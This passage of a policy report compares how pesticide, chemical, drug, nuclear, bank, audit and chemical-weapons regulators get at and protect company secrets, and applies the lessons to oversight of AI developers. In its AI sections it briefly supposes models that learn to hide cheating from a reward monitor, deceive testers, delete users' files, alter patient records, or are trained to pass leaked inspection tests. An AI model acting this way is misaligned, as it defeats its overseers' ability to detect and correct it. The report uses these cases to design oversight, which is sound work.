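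Courts are more suspicious of consent to searches when people need the licence to earn a living. In *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), racetrack workers had signed licence applications that waived objections to warrantless searches. The Second Circuit held that, despite the waivers, officials' searches of the workers' dormitory rooms were unlawful. The court in the Kansas kennel case took a similar view of a clause that treated a licence as consent.

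Courts are therefore most likely to uphold a consent clause if the search would be reasonable without it. A developer's agreement to produce evaluation records about named hazards, with a right to contest excessive demands, would have a good chance of being upheld, but an agreement to "any inspection the regulator considers necessary" would not. The rules on taking property through permit conditions support the same conclusion.

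Consent from users would not bind the developer either. New York's rental law required platforms to obtain hosts' consent to disclosure, which they could do by announcing that continued use of the site counted as agreement. Engelmayer thought this might satisfy the Stored Communications Act, because the platforms already warned hosts in their terms that officials might see their data. But those warnings did not waive the platforms' separate right to object.

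He also held that Airbnb had not lost its rights by obeying earlier subpoenas. McMahon, by contrast, treated the fact that major car services had followed the reporting rules for years without a constitutional challenge as a point in the city's favour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a new company should not lose its rights because older ones chose to cooperate. AI developers that now give outsiders access under voluntary commitments have reason to state in those agreements that they do not waive any objection to a future law.

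## Safety data and trade secrets in pesticides, chemicals and drugs

Companies that make hazardous products have been giving American regulators unpublished research for decades. Pesticide makers must study a product's effects on health and the environment before they can sell it, and drug makers must run trials on patients. Both also tell the regulator how they make the product. Makers of industrial chemicals usually send less, but the government can order more testing. Congress has set different rules in each field for which parts of the file the public may read.

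### Pesticides: open tests, secret formulas

*Monsanto* arose under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). Section 10 of that law, *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, gives the public access to the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide. It also covers data on how the pesticide affects people, animals and plants, and how long it lasts in soil. A manufacturer therefore cannot withhold a study showing that its product kills bees by calling the study a trade secret.

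Three kinds of information normally stay secret even when they appear in a safety study: the manufacturing and quality-control processes, the identity and quantity of the inert ingredients the maker deliberately added, and the methods for measuring those ingredients. An inert ingredient, such as a solvent, is anything in the product other than the chemical that acts on the pest. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, companies must put the confidential passages in a separate attachment at the back of the study so that officials do not have to search the whole document for them.

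EPA may publish even these details if it finds that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must give the company 30 days' notice, or at least ten if the danger is imminent, and the company can ask a court to block the release. EPA describes such disclosures as rare.

FIFRA also has its own secrecy offence, which fills some of the gaps in the Trade Secrets Act. It applies to former officials and to contractors, and carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

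A rival could use a published American study to get its own version of the pesticide approved in another country. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must therefore affirm that they will not pass it to a company that makes or sells pesticides overseas. EPA keeps a list of the people who see the data and gives their names to the manufacturer.

### Paying for a competitor's tests

In the United States, FIFRA protects the manufacturer's investment by requiring competitors to get permission before using its study results in their own applications during an exclusive-use period, even though they may read the published results. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021), exclusive use for a new active ingredient lasts ten years from the date EPA registers the pesticide. A company can gain up to three more years by adding minor uses, such as treatments for small-acreage crops.

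Once exclusive use ends, a competitor can rely on the data without permission if it offers to pay. The duty to pay ends 15 years after the original company submitted the data. If a company submitted a study in 2010 and EPA registered its pesticide in 2012, competitors would need permission until 2022, could use the study until 2025 if they offered to pay, and could use it without paying after that.

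If the two companies have not agreed on a price, or on a way of setting one, within 90 days of the offer, either can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator, whose fee they split. A competitor that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration, and an original owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. EPA does not delay the new registration while the companies settle the payment dispute.

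Congress adopted arbitration in 1978 because the previous system had failed. The 1972 amendments had left EPA to set the price when companies could not agree, and manufacturers claimed that even basic safety data was a trade secret that EPA could not use without their consent. EPA got bogged down cataloguing the data, companies sued, and a Senate report said new registrations "ground to a virtual halt". Large manufacturers negotiated the arbitration plan with the smaller firms that wanted to use their data.

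Thirteen large companies then challenged the arbitration system. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985), they argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the Constitution reserves such disputes for federal judges with life tenure. One of them, Stauffer, said its award was about $50 million too low after an arbitration that took many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript.

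The Court upheld the system, reasoning that Congress had created the right to payment as part of a public safety programme and could instead have charged later applicants a fee and subsidised the original testing. Judges could still review an award for fraud, misconduct or constitutional error. The Court did not decide whether Congress had given arbitrators too little guidance on how to set the payment.

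### Chemicals: the health-and-safety-study rule

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals, such as those in plastics, paints and cleaning products. Section 14 generally protects confidential business information, but a company cannot use it to keep a health and safety study secret. The law defines such a study as any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, including the underlying information. The rule applies to chemicals already on the market and to new ones that a company must report to EPA before manufacture. TSCA therefore makes some research available for disclosure earlier than FIFRA, whose disclosure rule begins with registration.

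EPA still may not release study information that would reveal how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of a mixture. For years the two sides fought over whether a company could also withhold the chemical's name. A worker who reads that an unnamed substance causes tumours in rats may not be able to tell whether they are handling it. In 2010 EPA announced that it would reject most secrecy claims for the identity of chemicals in health and safety studies.

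Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, supported that approach, arguing that the statute protected study data only if the data revealed a process or the make-up of a mixture. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018) argued that Congress had meant to release the studies while keeping confidential identities secret. The statute's present text gives each side something by protecting a formula or molecular structure, but only if it discloses a process or a mixture's proportions.

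Another dispute was about how much of a report counts as the study. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2024), an environmental group argued that the whole document should be public. The court sided with EPA, which excludes from the study the submitting company's name, any laboratory affiliated with it, and information on product development, marketing and costs. The judges reasoned that none of this bears on what the chemical does to people. An AI statute that opened "safety evaluations" without defining them would invite the same lawsuit.

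### Making companies justify secrecy

Before 2016, companies claimed secrecy for at least half of the information they submitted under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), according to older findings summarised by the Environmental Defense Fund (2025), which campaigns for more disclosure. They also claimed it for more than 20 per cent of health and safety studies and more than a quarter of the notices that warned EPA of a substantial risk.

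Congress tightened the rules in 2016. A company must now claim secrecy when it submits the information. It must state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires its release, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that nobody could readily discover it by reverse engineering. A company official must certify that these statements are true. The company must also give evidence for most claims, except those covering manufacturing processes, sales data and a few similar categories. To keep a chemical's identity secret, it must supply a generic name that describes the structure as closely as possible without revealing the secret.

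EPA has 90 days to decide. It must review nearly all claims about chemical identity and at least a quarter of the others that require evidence. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* count 25,027 cases subject to review that arrived between June 2016 and April 2025, and 10,693 final decisions:

| Outcome | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved all reviewed claims | 6,483 | 61% |
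| Rejected all reviewed claims | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and rejected others | 1,168 | 11% |

EPA rejected at least part of the company's confidentiality request in about two of every five decisions. This suggests that regulators should check confidentiality claims before accepting them. It does not prove that companies made claims in bad faith, because EPA can also reject a claim when the company fails to correct defective paperwork.

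Reviews are slow. Another 17,364 cases were still under review, far more than could have arrived in the previous 90 days. A missed deadline does not cancel a claim, so a backlog keeps information secret even when the claim is invalid.

Confidentiality claims that companies must support with evidence now expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension, and it can seek any number of extensions. The first claims were due to expire on 22 June 2026. In April, EPA (2026) published a list of claims expiring by the end of July and urged companies to check it. Claims for manufacturing processes have no fixed expiry date. If EPA bans a chemical, confidentiality is presumed to end for information about the banned uses, though the maker can object.

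### Contractors, doctors and emergencies

TSCA gives some people access to information that is kept from the public. EPA must share protected information with a contractor if it considers this necessary for the contractor's work. A doctor or nurse who needs a chemical's identity to treat a patient can get it by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, they get the information first, and the company can ask for the written explanation and signed agreement afterwards. Poison-control staff and firefighters can also get information this way in an emergency.

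Anyone who obtains information under these provisions and knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison, but a doctor may tell the patient what they need to know for treatment. Congressional committees can get all the information on written request. EPA must disclose information, without weighing the cost to the company, if it decides that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health. It normally gives 15 days' notice, but can skip this if the harm is imminent and substantial.

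### What drug inspectors may read

Under section 374 of title 21 of the US Code, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter a drug factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and giving written notice. The statute does not require a warrant. At plants that make medicines for people, inspectors may also examine records, files, processes and controls that bear on whether the company is breaking the law.

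The section bars inspectors from some files, including financial data, prices and most personnel records. It also excludes research data, but with a large exception for data on new drugs and medical devices that FDA rules require a company to report or keep open to inspection. Those rules cover drugs in human trials, so inspectors can check a trial's patient records against the results the company reported. Inspectors have a much weaker claim to see early laboratory work on a compound the company never tested in people.

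Section 331(j) of the same title forbids anyone to reveal a trade secret about a "method or process" acquired through these inspections or drug applications, except to department officials, a court in a relevant case, or Congress. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, it also forbids using the secret for one's own advantage, so an inspector who traded shares based on a company's manufacturing problem might violate the drug law even without disclosing the problem to anyone. Because the ban is so strict, Congress has had to write separate provisions that let the FDA share protected material with contractors and foreign regulators.

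### The fight over trial data

American law treats much of a clinical trial report as confidential, even though the report doesn't explain how to make the drug. The FDA publishes redacted versions of its own reviews of newly approved drugs, and federal law requires companies to post summary results for many trials. The full reports, which can run to thousands of pages, are much harder to get. By statute, the safety and effectiveness data in a drug application generally becomes available on request only at certain points, such as when the FDA could approve the first generic copy or when the company abandons the application.

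Researchers want the full reports because summaries can mislead. Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. Reviewers from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international research network, spent years pressing Roche, the drug's maker, for the complete trial reports. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

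Manufacturers argue that a full trial report shows competitors how to design a successful trial and which measurements persuaded the regulator. American courts have often accepted this argument. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1999), a consumer group asked for records on drugs that companies had abandoned because of health or safety problems, and argued that release would stop other companies repeating the same mistakes. The D.C. Circuit refused to weigh that benefit against the owner's commercial interest because it thought Congress had already done so when it wrote the Freedom of Information Act. The journalist Charles Seife later sought trial records for eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA had approved over the objections of some of its own reviewers. In 2022 the Second Circuit let the agency withhold parts of those records.

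Redaction can also delay the release of records that nobody disputes the public should get. When a group of scientists requested the files behind Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, the FDA proposed to process 500 pages a month, which would have taken decades. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered the agency to process 55,000 pages a month.

The FDA has recently become more open about rejections. In 2025 it published more than 200 letters explaining why it had initially refused to approve drugs, and then said it would release new ones promptly. A 2015 *BMJ* study by FDA staff compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases, which mentioned only about 14 per cent of the agency's specific criticisms.

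#### The European approach

Under a policy adopted in 2014, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical reports behind applications for EU-wide approval, including applications that fail or that the company withdraws. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides. The agency reports that it accepted commercial redactions on about 0.01 per cent of 1.3 million pages in the policy's first year. It does not publish individual patients' records, and its terms of use forbid using the reports to seek approval for a rival drug. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023, beginning with drugs with new active substances.

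The main court case arose under a separate EU law that lets people request documents. PTC Therapeutics sells Translarna, another muscular dystrophy drug. Another pharmaceutical company asked for the report of a Translarna trial, and the EMA agreed to release it after removing some details, including batch numbers and a method for measuring the drug's concentration. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it, although the court's legal adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended the opposite. The judges held that the agency did not have to presume that trial reports are confidential. A company must show specifically how releasing a particular passage would harm it, and a hypothetical risk is not enough.

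The EU can publish this data partly because drug makers have protections other than secrecy. Under the law that applied to Translarna, a generic company could not rely on the original maker's data for eight years, even if it had read the data. The United States has a similar rule, with a basic period of five years for new active ingredients, so the difference in how much each publishes reflects a policy choice more than a difference in what companies stand to lose.

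### What carries over to AI

A toxicologist can report that a chemical damages the liver at a certain dose without disclosing the temperature of the factory's reactor. Many AI findings, such as the share of test runs in which an agent deleted users' files, can be reported just as easily without revealing trade secrets. For these findings, a law could adopt FIFRA's method almost directly by listing the facts about a model's behaviour that are always public and requiring the developer to put protected details in an attachment.

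Explanations of failures are harder to separate from trade secrets. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever an automatic monitor finds no cheating in its work, and the model learns to hide its cheating from the monitor. An honest account of the failure has to describe the reward, which is part of the training method. If the developer deletes that part, competitors learn that something went wrong but not how to avoid it. The consumer group in the 1999 drug case faced the same difficulty and lost. TSCA's generic names suggest a partial solution. The developer could state in the public report that the monitor's output influenced the reward, and keep the exact formula and training settings in the confidential attachment.

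Some AI findings are dangerous to publish, because a detailed report that a certain style of prompt defeats a model's safeguards against biological misuse also shows readers how to defeat them. The pesticide and chemical laws allow emergency disclosure because they assume that people are safer once they know about a hazard. An AI regulator would sometimes need to warn the public that a flaw exists, give the details only to those who can fix it or defend against it, and publish the rest later. TSCA's rules on disclosure to doctors and firefighters are a better guide for this than its publication rule. The delay should have a deadline, because developers could otherwise cite security to withhold information that they can no longer protect as a trade secret.

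FIFRA's duty to publish test methods would also cause problems for AI review. Unlike toxicity tests, which still work after their protocols are published, many AI tests would become unreliable if their questions were public. Regulators could publish what a test measures, how they score it and a few sample questions, and keep the other questions private until they retire the test.

Exclusive use has only a narrow application in AI. It works for pesticides because the data is valuable mainly for getting a registration, and the government can refuse to register a competitor that has not paid. A rival AI laboratory that reads about a better training method can use it without asking any agency. Under an AI licensing law, the pesticide system would suit a company that builds a product on another's model and wants to rely on the original developer's safety tests. The company could offer to pay the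 developer, and an arbitrator could set the price if they disagreed.

The duty to justify secrecy claims would work well for AI, but it would need a different timetable. Ten years is far too long to protect most AI research without a second review, and a model may be obsolete before an agency with a backlog like EPA's gets to the developer's claim. Letting secrecy claims lapse whenever the agency is late would punish developers for the government's delay and encourage takings suits. A shorter expiry period, random checks and penalties for false certification would be safer.

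An AI law would also have to deal with reports from companies that use a model but did not build it. EPA's 2023 rule made some companies defend the secrecy of a chemical's identity even though they knew the substance only by a code number, and the original maker could lose its protection if they failed to. The D.C. Circuit struck down that requirement. A hospital reporting that an AI agent had altered patient records would be in a similar position, since it could not know which details of the incident would expose the developer's methods. The regulator should ask the developer before publishing those details.

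The drug law's research exclusion would be the most dangerous part to copy unchanged. The exception to it works reasonably well because a company must test a drug on people to get it approved, and that testing opens the records to inspectors. An AI developer, however, can use a powerful model for its own research for months and never sell it. A law that opened research records only when a model went on sale would miss that period, so the duty to open them should begin earlier, for example when the developer first lets the model run experiments or change code on its internal systems.

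## Inspectors inside nuclear plants, banks, audit firms and treaty sites

Pesticide and drug regulators mostly read what companies send them. Nuclear and bank regulators keep staff at the largest businesses all year, and audit and chemical weapons inspectors visit to read files or walk through a plant. These four regimes are the closest working precedents for embedded evaluators at AI laboratories, and each has a well-documented failure.

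### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, began stationing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two to each operating site. Section 50.70 of the commission's regulations, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires a plant to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed the site's security and radiation rules. The wording was the same in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that tracks federal rules. An executive order of May 2025 told the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so the wording may have changed since then.

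The plant must also provide an office, with about 250 square feet as a guide, and pay for its heating, lighting and cleaning. The rule, in an archived NRC copy, requires the office to have "visual and acoustic privacy", so a worker can talk to an inspector without a manager listening. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. AI developers have discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work, which would defeat the purpose of both rules.

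Inspectors may examine the premises, activities, materials and records connected with the licence, which can include a supplier's secret fuel designs. Section 2.390 of the regulations governs how the commission handles such secrets once it holds them. A company that wants the commission to withhold a document must mark it and submit a sworn statement explaining why disclosure would harm its competitive position. The commission then decides, and it can release even a genuine trade secret if the public's right to understand the basis for a proposed action outweighs the harm to the company.

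The commission publishes most inspection reports and grades safety findings by colour, from green for very low significance to red for high. It generally withholds details of security weaknesses. People living nearby can therefore read that a pump failed its test without seeing the manufacturer's drawings.

Daily access did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through most of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressurised coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully report them. The commission's inspector general found that officials had let the plant postpone a safety shutdown partly because of the cost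 to its owner. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the commission, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had all the access they needed, but they lacked the expertise to interpret what they saw and a reliable way to pass it to someone who could. An evaluator at an AI laboratory could likewise miss the significance of an odd passage in an agent's transcript and fail to pass it on.

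### Banks

Federal statutes let examiners look into all of a bank's affairs, and a bank that refused them would risk losing its charter or deposit insurance. At the largest banks, a dedicated team monitors the business throughout the year and carries out formal examinations. According to the Federal Reserve, the monitoring includes regular meetings with managers and reviews of the bank's internal risk reports. A federal statute also lets a bank show examiners a document covered by attorney-client privilege without losing the privilege against anyone else. An AI law would need a similar provision if lawmakers wanted developers to share their lawyers' incident reports.

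The public learns very little of what examiners find. Regulators publish formal enforcement orders, but they treat examination reports, ratings and related letters as confidential supervisory information. According to the Sun Journal, this material legally belongs to the Federal Reserve, so a bank may not reveal its own rating, and an examiner who leaks the material can face a fine or jail. FOIA's Exemption 8 covers examination reports by name, so the regulator can withhold them without showing that a particular passage is commercially sensitive.

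Regulators give two reasons for keeping bank examinations confidential. Banks will be more candid if they know their answers will stay private, and publishing a bad rating could start a run and destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. But the secrecy disadvantages depositors, whom the examinations are meant to protect.

#### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits passed $200 billion in early 2022, and by the end of that year more than 94 per cent of them exceeded the federal insurance limit. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose.

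Examiners foresaw much of this. In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals. They discussed lowering its ratings that autumn, but their superiors wanted more evidence first, and the bank did not receive the lower ratings until August 2022. In November 2022 examiners told the bank that its interest-rate model was unreliable. They scheduled a full review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023, according to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings.

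On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March and another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* include a draft agreement, dated the day of the closure, requiring the bank to fix its problems. By May the government estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

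#### What the secrecy cost

Investors could find the bond losses in the bank's published accounts, but they could not see that examiners had judged its plans for a cash shortage inadequate. A large depositor who knew this might have moved some money in 2021, when the bank still had time to adjust. Publishing the finding would also have let outsiders ask why the examiners were waiting.

Secrecy also affected how the Fed ran itself. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. The Federal Reserve OIG reports that senior officials considered removing him once they were discussing lowering the bank's ratings. They kept him, partly because removing him might have revealed confidential information and signalled that the bank was in decline. The OIG heard no evidence that he influenced supervision, but thought the arrangement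 looked like a conflict of interest.

The case for publishing bank ratings is weaker than this history suggests, because the ratings were wrong. When the bank failed, its overall rating was 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, which by definition meant it was unlikely to fail. Its liquidity rating, for the ability to meet withdrawals, was a satisfactory 2. These ratings would have reassured depositors. Depositors would have learned more from the specific findings, although releasing them all at once might have caused the run two years early.

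The danger of a bank run has no close equivalent in AI. If a finding that a model deceived its testers is published, the developer may lose customers, but the model does not become more deceptive. The fear of a run is therefore no reason for an AI regulator to withhold such a finding.

#### Reviews that outsiders cannot check

In April 2023 the Fed published its own review, written in about six weeks by staff who had not supervised the bank. It found that managers had failed to control the bank's risks, and that supervisors had underestimated the problems and then acted too slowly (Federal Reserve, 2023). Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. The review concluded that this shift probably contributed to the delays.

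The Fed released the supervisory letters and ratings with the review because it judged that the public interest in an exceptional failure outweighed confidentiality. A witness with ties to the banking industry told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the released record was "both selective and incomplete" and did not properly explain who made the supervisory decisions or why.

In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first results of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. According to her summary, reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), staff knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, but examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Bowman said that the 2018 loosening of regulation had not caused the delays, which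 conflicts with part of the 2023 review.

Outsiders had little way to tell which account was right, because the Fed did not release Starling's full report and the firm said it could not share it without its client's permission. Senators had already objected in a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed the looser rules as Bowman's predecessor. Bowman still cited the review in testimony published on 30 November to explain a reorganisation of bank supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

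One of the Fed's responses would suit an AI regulator. Examination teams must now send supervision leaders a monthly report of any matter they were unsure whether to act on. That gives a junior inspector a routine way to raise a doubt without proving it first.

#### Changes to bank secrecy in 2026

In a joint statement on 16 July, bank regulators said that examiners could review highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government computers. They also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours about any material breach involving its supervisory information, unless the law prevented it (FDIC (2026)). An AI regulator could likewise review model weights at the developer's premises, so that a hack of the regulator's systems would expose less.

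Two of the regulators have proposed relaxing the secrecy rules. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that banks could generally share confidential supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. The proposal from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, would also end heightened secrecy after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) presents the changes as a better balance between candour and accountability. The changes would mostly help banks do business, and depositors would still not get information in time to use it.

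### Audit firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It is a private nonprofit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States, and to register it must agree to cooperate with the board's demands for documents and testimony. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers, interview the auditors and test the firm's quality control system.

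The law bars private litigants from obtaining the material the board collects and exempts it from FOIA. The board may share it with the SEC and certain other regulators. Its public report on each inspection describes faulty audits without naming the clients. The board publishes its criticism of a firm's quality-control system only if the firm fails to fix the defects to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

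The threat of publication gives firms a reason to make repairs quickly, and a firm may speak more openly if admitting a problem does not immediately bring bad publicity. But investors rely on a flawed auditor for up to a year without knowing it, and they cannot judge whether the repairs the board accepted were adequate. An AI law could give developers a similar period to fix a faulty monitoring system, but it should last weeks rather than a year and exclude defects that already expose users to harm.

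#### The leak to KPMG

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspector, who took confidential board documents with him and told his new superiors which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. He later got more lists through former colleagues. One source was Jeffrey Wada, a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. In early 2017 Wada passed on that year's inspection plans. KPMG partners used the lists to re-examine audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived.

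The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that the board would inspect her audit and reported the leak. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed those involved. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. Sweet and several others pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million that year to settle a case that also covered cheating on its internal training exams.

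Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and in a separate case in 2022 the Second Circuit held that a government agency's confidential plans did not count as its property. The convictions of Wada and Middendorf were thrown out on that reasoning. The Trade Secrets Act did not apply either, because it covers federal employees and Congress had specified that the board's staff are not federal employees. A law that relied on private organisations to audit AI developers could leave the same gap. Such a law should make leaking an inspection plan a crime in its own right, because a developer that knew which tests were coming could train its model to pass them.

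#### The board in 2026

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. A change of government can quickly alter such a body, as happened with the PCAOB. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair in July 2025. On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members (Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Republicans in Congress had tried to abolish the board in 2025 and transfer its work to the SEC, but Senate budget rules stopped them.

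The board's 2026 budget is $362 million, 9 per cent less than in 2025, and the cuts include $6 million from inspections, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*. Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' own internal assessments to identify risky audits, which he thinks could let the board inspect more of them (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). He also plans to modify a new quality-control standard that firms call too burdensome, but keep its start date of 15 December 2026 (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). In June he warned that the board could become obsolete if it did not change within three to five years (Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026)).

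Using a firm's own risk assessments saves time, but it lets the firm influence where inspectors look. If an AI regulator adopted the method, it should also pick some tests and logs at random.

### Chemical plants under a weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires countries to declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants to check that nobody is diverting chemicals to weapons. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, even if the site was never declared.

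Companies feared that foreign inspectors would steal their processes, so the treaty provides for managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether banned or regulated substances are present, so that inspectors don't learn a product's full recipe. It may also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. A host that blocks access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

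That last duty is the most useful part for AI. If a developer refused to show its training recipe to a reviewer who wanted to know whether training rewarded the model for evading a monitor, the developer would have to offer some other proof, such as a supervised look at the relevant part of the reward code. Random selection would suit agent transcripts, because the developer could not predict which ones the reviewer would open.

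#### The confidentiality annex and US law

The treaty's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to classify sensitive information and restrict it to staff who need it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. The annex exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secrets got out could not recover damages from the OPCW.

Congress filled that gap with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets a company sue the United States if an OPCW official discloses its secrets. Once the company produces enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove it. This is far more generous to companies than the ordinary rules for leaks by federal officials. The Act also exempts confidential business information from FOIA, and an American official who wilfully discloses or misuses it can go to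 prison for up to five years.

A plant's owner may refuse entry. The government must then get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. The Act also keeps inspectors out of financial, pricing, personnel and research data as far as the treaty allows. That limit makes sense for checking which chemicals are in the tanks, but, like the drug law's research exclusion, it would suit an AI safety review poorly.

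Few details of any inspection reach the public. The inspected country receives the report, and the OPCW publishes general summaries. Member governments can obtain more detail under the confidentiality rules. Confidential information has sometimes leaked. In 2020 an OPCW inquiry found that two former officials had breached their confidentiality obligations in a dispute over its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria. The leaked papers concerned the organisation's own reasoning, not a company's secrets.

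The treaty's worst failure was also in Syria. The government joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped destroy, but it hid part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the programme, several times the number Syria had declared. The treaty allowed challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but no country had ever requested one, because doing so meant formally accusing another government. An AI regulator should be able to look beyond the models a developer has reported without having to accuse it of anything.

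### Comparing the four regimes

| Regime | Is access a condition of doing business? | What the public normally learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes, under the reactor licence | Inspection reports and graded findings, without proprietary or security details |
| Banks | Yes, under the charter and deposit insurance | Formal enforcement orders, but not ratings or examination reports |
| Audit firms | Yes, through registration | Faulty audits with clients unnamed, and quality-control defects left unrepaired after a year |
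| Chemical plants | No, and the owner can insist on a warrant | General summaries |

A frontier developer currently resembles the chemical company more than the others because it needs no federal licence to operate. The 1998 Act shows that Congress can provide for intrusive inspections of unlicensed companies, with consent or, if a company refuses, a warrant. Licensing would let inspectors be present more continuously, as they are at reactors and banks, but it would also bring disputes over licence conditions and consent that a warrant avoids.

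The nuclear model for publication fits most AI findings best because it separates information about the hazard from information about the design, and lets the regulator overrule a secrecy claim when the public needs to understand a decision. It would be reasonable to add the audit board's publication delay for weaknesses in a developer's internal procedures.

#### Keeping inspectors at a distance

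An inspector who spends years in the same building may come to see problems as the managers do, or may hope to work for them. The NRC generally moves resident inspectors to another site after seven years and bars them from owning shares in the companies they inspect. A senior bank examiner may not take a job with a bank for a year after supervising it, and examiners commit a crime if they accept loans from banks they examine. The OPCW relies on short visits by changing teams, does not send inspectors to their own countries, and normally limits staff to seven years' service. Short visits give its inspectors little chance to make friends at a plant, but also less time to get to know the plant.

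None of these rules protects an inspector from pressure by superiors. In 2026 senators asked Federal Reserve Vice Chair Bowman about reports that she might have pressured bank examiners or removed them from their posts after bank executives complained (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*). The letter does not establish that this happened. A statute could reduce the risk by requiring agencies to send an inspector general written reasons for removing an inspector.

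Only two of the audit board's five members may be certified accountants, and an accountant who becomes chair must have been out of practice for at least five years. Logothetis meets that test, having retired in 2019 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, according to the PCAOB. Such experience helps a chair understand how audits go wrong, but it can also make the firms' complaints sound more reasonable than they are. Sweet's direct move to KPMG, and Wada's hope of following him, show that staff who know the inspection plans need restrictions too.

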